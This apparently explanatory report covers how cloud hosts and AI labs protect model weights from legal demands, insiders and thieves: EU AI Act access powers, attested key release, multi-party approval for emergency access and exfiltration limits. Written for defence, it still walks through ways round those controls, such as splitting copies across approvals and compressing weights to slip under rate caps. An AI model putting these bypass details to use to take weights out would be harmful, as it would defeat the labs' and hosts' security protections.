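Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as Claude and GPT. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

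The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets evaluators send prompts to a model without holding its weights. The article does not mention weights, but "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly include letting experts examine them on the lab's machines, for example to study what happens inside the model as it answers. The phrase is harder to read as a right to take a copy, and a lab would have a strong argument that demanding one was disproportionate if inspection would be enough.

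The Commission sends its request to the model's provider, normally the lab rather than the host, so the lab knows about it. The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about the model's testing and safeguards. A lab that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

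Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They are too new for their limits to be clear, and the Commission does not appear to have publicly demanded weights.

American export law could conflict with a demand for weights from Europe or elsewhere. A Biden-era rule briefly added weights to the list of export-controlled technologies, and the US Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company, according to Lawfare. In June 2026, the department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to the Miami Herald. The order restricted who could use the models and, as far as is known, did not require Anthropic to hand over any weights. But if the department required a licence to export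 weights, a lab could face a European fine for withholding them and American penalties for handing them over.

### What hosts do when a demand arrives

Microsoft, Google and AWS all say they try to redirect government requests for a customer's data to that customer. Since 2020, Microsoft has also promised to challenge every government request for a business or public-sector customer's data where it has a lawful basis to do so. These promises could help a lab that rents machines, but if the host runs the model itself, the lab would need a similar promise in its contract.

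The companies admit that they may lose such a challenge. At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement in June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. The data belonged to public bodies, but Microsoft would have the same difficulty promising a French lab that no American court could order it to disclose the lab's weights.

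Since July 2020, when AWS began counting, it has reported no requests that led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. If a lab's weights count as such content, this suggests that AWS had given the government no weights from its foreign data centres as of the latest report. The count excludes data stored inside the United States, where American labs probably keep many copies of their weights.

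Transparency reports are a poor way to find out whether anyone has demanded weights. They give the number of requests and affected accounts but not the kinds of file involved, so an order for a model would look like an order for an email account. US law also lets companies report the number of intelligence orders they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so readers could not detect a single secret demand for weights.

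### When a host says it cannot comply

A company can sometimes defeat a legal demand by designing its systems so that it doesn't have what the government wants. Pfefferkorn gives the example of warrants that required Google to identify every phone near a crime scene. These warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those Google received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored location data and could no longer provide the information.

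If the lab encrypts its stored weights and keeps the key, the host can give investigators only an unreadable file. But this encryption doesn't protect the weights once the model is running, so a government could ask the host to build a way to extract them from memory. For AWS, that might mean signing a software update that gives an operator access to a Nitro server.

The best-known American precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple objected to being made to build a tool to defeat its own security. In March, the FBI got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request, so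 no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

In a New York case, another judge refused to make Apple help unlock a phone. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer", as quoted by Rozenshtein. A host could cite that decision if a court ordered it to alter its own systems. But its case would be weaker than Apple's in one respect, because Apple had sold the phone, whereas the host still owns and runs the server. Rozenshtein also thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorises compulsion, than it did under the All Writs Act.

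Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the means to comply with future warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice unless the government permits it.

In early 2025, news organisations reported that Apple had received a British notice requiring access to the encrypted backups of users around the world. That February, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain. It also challenged the notice before a tribunal, which refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice covering only British users.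 There was no public ruling in 2025 on whether either notice was lawful.

Apple could withdraw one feature from one country and continue to sell phones there. A host that received a notice about its AI servers could likewise stop running a lab's model in Britain, but it might be unable to tell the lab why. If it complied, the means of access it created could work on every server running the same software, including those in other countries. It is uncertain whether the law covers weights, since Parliament wrote these powers to give investigators access to communications and data about those communications.

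### What the lab's own key can do

A customer-managed key helps protect a lab from a secret order to its host, as long as only the lab can release the key. The government then has to go to the lab for the key, which gives the lab a chance to object. If another company holds the key, the government can order that company to release it and may be able to forbid the company from telling the lab.

Holding the key does not protect the lab from an order addressed to it. The lab can decrypt its own weights, so it has control of them and cannot claim that complying is technically impossible. In the United States, companies also have no right to withhold evidence on the ground that it would incriminate them. The lab can argue that the order is unlawful or too broad, or offer an inspection instead of a copy. If it loses and still refuses, a court can fine it until it complies.

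## How can emergency access to weights be limited or removed?

A host can remove its engineers' emergency login to the servers that hold a lab's weights, but it could still reach the weights by installing new software. The lab can guard against that by holding the decryption key and releasing it only to machines that run software the lab has approved. If engineers still need to log in, the host can require approval from several people, including some at the lab. It can also limit what an approved engineer can do, so that one mistaken approval does not lead to the loss of the whole model.

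### Removing the login

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the most thorough public example of a system without a login. The system runs AI models that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. Apple wrote that even with good rules for granting emergency access, limits on an engineer who is already using it are exceptionally difficult to enforce. For example, someone backing up a live server in a hurry could accidentally copy users' data.

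Apple ruled out any privileged route around its privacy protections, "even when working to resolve an outage or other severe incident". The servers have no remote command line, debugging tools or general-purpose logging system, and can send out only the logs and measurements that Apple specified and audited in advance. Staff can't add a tool later, because each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can change the list of approved code while the server is running.

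Mantle, the engine behind Amazon Bedrock, also has no login and accepts only signed updates. Apple goes further by letting outsiders check its software. It publishes the software for researchers to inspect and records a measurement of every release in a public log that it cannot secretly alter. A user's device sends a prompt only to a server that proves through attestation that it is running a logged release.

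Apple's promises cover users' data, not its models' weights, though an engineer without a login would still struggle to copy weights from a running server. The public check protects prompts because the user's device holds them and can refuse to send them. To protect weights in the same way, a lab needs something that withholds them from a server running the wrong software. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* suggests encrypting the weights and decrypting them only inside the sealed environment that protects users' prompts. It predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems of this general kind by mid-2027.

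In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which put it in a position much like that of a lab that uses an outside host. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access still applies and covers everything from firmware to applications. Apple alone decides which software its devices will trust. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so anyone forging an attestation would have to defeat each vendor's hardware.

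The arrangement suggests that a host will give up emergency logins on its own machines for a customer that is important enough. A smaller lab may not have Apple's bargaining power. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a preview period that summer.

### Repairing a server through new software

If the engineer in the three-in-the-morning example could not log in, she would look at the preset measurements and restart the servers. If the fault came back, she would try to reproduce it on a test machine, write a fix, have colleagues review and sign it, and install it. If she could not find the cause from the measurements, she might need one release to add a measurement and another to fix the fault. The repair could take hours or days, instead of minutes at a command line.

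This design moves trust from the people who can log in to the people who approve and sign software. A malicious release could read the weights from memory and send them out. More people would normally see the release than an engineer's login session, but during an outage they would be under pressure to approve a fix quickly.

A public log only partly solves this problem. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. Researchers might therefore find malicious code long after it had run, and a thief could need less than an hour to steal the weights. The log would deter a company that cared about its reputation, but a lab that wants to prevent theft has to check the software before it runs.

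Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both the lab and the host be able to read the source code of the program that handles the weights. But whoever builds the program from that code, or an intruder on the computer used to build it, could add something that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which the lab and the host each build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. The lab could then detect a hidden addition without trusting the host's engineers.

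Attestation also proves only what the hardware has measured. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, audited a private AI service and found that its attestation could not show whether anyone had added an administrator's login key to the sealed environment. A lab that relies on attestation should therefore ask whether it would reveal an added login key.

### Letting the lab hold the key

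With attested key release, a machine receives the decryption key only if its attestation matches the lab's list of approved software. Unlike Google's Key Access Justifications, this check depends on the software rather than the stated reason for access, so a false support ticket would not help a thief. If the host deployed an emergency software update, its measurement would not be on the list, and the updated servers could not load the weights until the lab approved the update.

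The strength of this veto depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The lab's own account at the host is the most convenient, because the host's key service may already be able to check attestations. But an intruder who took over the lab's administrator account could edit the rules and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the host could bypass the rules. AWS says its operators have no technical means of reaching customers' keys, so a lab using AWS would be relying on that claim.
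- A machine that the lab controls elsewhere takes the decision away from the host. The lab then has to build a secure key service, protect its network connection and check attestations correctly, all of which are difficult.
- The sealed environment that runs the model can also contain the key service, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is hard to build, because some sealed machines have no permanent storage for a key.

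A machine outside the host probably gives the lab the clearest veto over emergency access, because the lab's staff can decide on each new release when the host asks for it.

Anyone who can edit the list of approved software can in effect decrypt the weights, so the lab should require at least two people to agree to a change. The chip maker Nvidia has published a design for attested key release, and its *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator of the key service among the threats the design does not stop. The design also doesn't stop physical attacks or side channels (indirect leaks through, for example, timing or power use). The host can still switch the machines off, so the lab depends on it to keep the model running.

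For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances to request the key. But if servers fail overnight, someone at the lab has to bring the key service online before any replacement can start.

The lab also has to remove old releases from its approved list. If an old release has a known security flaw, a thief could start it, obtain the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Removing old releases can slow repairs, because returning to the previous release is often the quickest way to end an outage. A lab can keep one recent release approved for that purpose, but must remove it if somebody finds a serious flaw in it.

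Withholding the decryption key stops servers from loading the weights, but it does not affect a server that has already loaded them, because that server uses the decrypted copy in its memory and no longer needs the key. Somebody would have to wipe the server or turn it off, and the host controls the server's power.

A lab could build a time limit into the approved software. Each server would request new permission every hour and erase its copy of the weights if permission was not granted. The lab could then withdraw the model within about an hour, as long as nobody had tampered with the servers. But if the lab's key service failed for more than an hour, the whole model would go offline. A time limit also would not affect a copy that someone had already stolen.

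It is unclear how widely labs use this approach for their most valuable models. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a high-level overview with no deployable version, though Anthropic may have built more than it has published.

### Requiring several people to agree

Some faults appear only on a live server, so an engineer may have to request access to examine it. The cloud host and the lab need to decide who must approve the request.

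*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes AccessManager, a service that controlled employees' access to the research computers OpenAI ran on Azure. When somebody requested access, the service sent the request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time.

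OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that employees would not request broad permissions for small tasks, but a person had to check the suggestions. It also required several approvals for changes to its infrastructure software, which helps protect the release route. However, it allowed exceptions to its security rules if other controls compensated for them.

OpenAI has since described similar controls, but in less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* includes the goal that "break-glass is exceptional". It also calls for AI agents to have time-limited permission for specific actions, without sharing credentials. These are tasks for the new manager, so they don't show what OpenAI has already achieved.

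OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company reduced standing privileges in its research environment as part of a wider tightening of security. It also says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays".

OpenAI designed these controls for its own staff. When a cloud host stores a lab's weights, the approvers should ideally include people from both companies, because the host's approver is more likely to understand the repair and the lab's approver has more reason to protect the weights.

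The number of approvers affects both how quickly repairs can start and how easily a thief can get permission. Suppose that each approver is reachable in time with probability 0.9 and would approve a bad request with probability 0.1, and that these events are independent. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

If two approvers must both agree, the chance that both are reachable is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so an honest engineer would be unable to get a decision almost one time in five. The chance that both wrongly approve is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

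If any two of four approvers are enough, a request fails for lack of approvers only when none or exactly one is reachable. The chance that at least two are reachable is

1 − 0.1<sup>4</sup> − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.9963, or 99.6%.

The chance that at least two wrongly approve is

1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.0523, or 5.2%.

The larger pool of four approvers almost eliminates the delays, but makes wrongful approval about five times as likely, because a dishonest engineer needs to fool only two of the four. This estimate assumes that the engineer waits until all four are reachable.

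The larger pool also lets the host approve a request without anyone at the lab if two of the four approvers work for the host. The lab and the host could instead require approval from at least one of two people at each company. The chance of reaching enough people is then (1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or 98.0%, and the chance of wrongful approval is (1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or 3.6%.

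| Rule | Enough approvers are reachable | A bad request succeeds | A bad request succeeds if all the host's approvers are part of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two, one from each company | 81% | 1% | 10% |
| Any two of four, two from each company | 99.6% | 5.2% | 100% |
| One of two from each company | 98.0% | 3.6% | 19% |

Approvers who copy one another provide much less protection. If the second of two approvers always follows the first, the chance of wrongful approval rises from 1% to 10%. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself, the chance is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%. If everyone in a pool of four follows whoever answers first, the chance is again 10%. The approval system should therefore hide each person's decision until the others have made theirs.

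Approvers may also all become unreachable at once. If they all depend on one messaging system that works 90% of the time, no approval rule can work more than 90% of the time, however many approvers there are. The lab's approvers need a way to receive requests that does not depend on the host's cloud.

### Limiting what an approved engineer can do

Since approvers will sometimes make mistakes, the host should also limit the damage that one approval can cause. It can give the engineer a fixed list of diagnostic commands instead of an open command line, and end her access after a short time. It can also restrict outgoing data, as OpenAI's research environment did in 2024 by blocking connections to any internet address not on an approved list.

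Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, though its May 2025 report on ASL-3 protections called these limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. Security systems can also block unusually fast transfers. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief who had got past many other defences would still find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. It was also still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which matters for emergency access because an urgent repair is an obvious reason to ask for an exception.

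A stricter option is to keep weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted this would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much the isolation would slow its work, and it planned to deploy some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

The arithmetic shows how much a limit on speed can achieve. Suppose a lab's weights take up 2 TB, and each approval gives an engineer four hours of access with outgoing data capped at 20 MB per second. Four hours is 14,400 seconds, so she could take

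20 MB × 14,400 = 288,000 MB = 288 GB,

which is 14.4% of the weights. That fraction would probably not give her a working model. But seven such approvals would allow 2,016 GB, which is enough for a complete copy. One patient engineer could collect it over several months, or seven engineers could take a part each on the same night, and none of them would exceed the cap. The host therefore has to add up outgoing data across all approvals, engineers and machines that involve the same model.

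Compression makes the problem worse. If the weights use 16 bits per parameter and the engineer can reduce them to 4 bits on the server, she has only 500 GB to move, and two approvals are enough. The compressed model might perform somewhat worse but could still be valuable. Limiting her to a fixed list of commands prevents her from running a compression program.

The limit can be much lower than 20 MB per second, since diagnostic logs are usually small. If each approval allowed 1 GB in total, a thief would need 2,000 approvals to copy the full weights, or 500 if the weights were compressed first.

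The host can't apply the same limit to every connection, because it has to move whole copies of the model to replacement servers. It can let encrypted copies travel quickly inside the data centre and apply the strict limit at the boundary. The engineers who repair servers should not be able to raise that limit, and the lab should receive an alert if anyone does. An executive could still order a change, so the limit mainly protects against individual engineers and people who have stolen their credentials.

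### A sample procedure

The procedure below combines the four designs for a host that runs a lab's model as a managed service. No company is known to use it in this form, and the numbers and durations are illustrative. It assumes that the weights are 2 TB and that the lab controls the decryption key.

| Step | Rule | Cost in repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The host first restarts the failed servers, redirects traffic and loads the model on clean machines. An engineer may request access to a live server only if the fault returns. | About half an hour to reload the model over a ten-gigabit connection |
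| Approvers | One of two people on call at the host and one of two at the lab must agree. None of them may be the engineer who asked. If either company does not answer within 15 minutes, the request fails. | Up to 15 minutes, or longer if nobody at one company answers |
| Permitted actions | The engineer may run diagnostic commands from a fixed list on one server. She may not open a command line, copy memory, attach storage or run her own code. | None if the list is good enough, but hours or days if she needs a new release |
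| Notice to the lab | The lab immediately receives the request, every command and the amount of outgoing data, through a channel outside the host's cloud. | Almost none |
| Expiry | Access ends after one hour or 1 GB of outgoing data. All approvals for the model share a total of 20 GB, which only the lab can reset. The host then wipes the server and reloads the model. | A new approval for each further hour, and another half-hour to reload |
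| Review | Within one working day, people from both companies who did not approve the request compare the commands with the fault. Each month, they look for faults that keep causing requests. | None during the outage |
| Drills | Every three months, the companies rehearse an outage that disables the host's login system. They also send the approvers a false request. | None during a real outage |

If the engineer in the three-in-the-morning example followed this procedure, she might start examining a live server 45 minutes later than if she could open a command line immediately. She would spend most of that time trying to reload the model, which might fix the fault.

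The delay could be much longer if the fault required new software. The lab would have to read the change, check that its own build matched the host's, and have two people add the release to the approved list. It could shorten the delay by keeping reviewers on call and approving one earlier release for emergencies. A lab with only one host would have to keep its model offline while it waited.

The procedure deliberately has no break-glass route to the weights in memory. If nobody at the lab answers, the host can still restart servers, redirect traffic and delete its copies of the model, but nobody may inspect the memory. Under the earlier assumptions, about 2% of access requests would fail because too few approvers were reachable. Both companies would have to accept in advance that some outages would last longer as a result, because an exception for these cases would also let in a dishonest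 engineer who asked for access while the lab's approvers were asleep.

The monthly review is meant to identify where the host should add a diagnostic command or measurement, so that emergency access doesn't become routine, as it did in hospitals. The drills would measure how often approvers answer and how often they approve a false request. The companies could then replace the assumed rates of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own figures and change the number of approvers if necessary.
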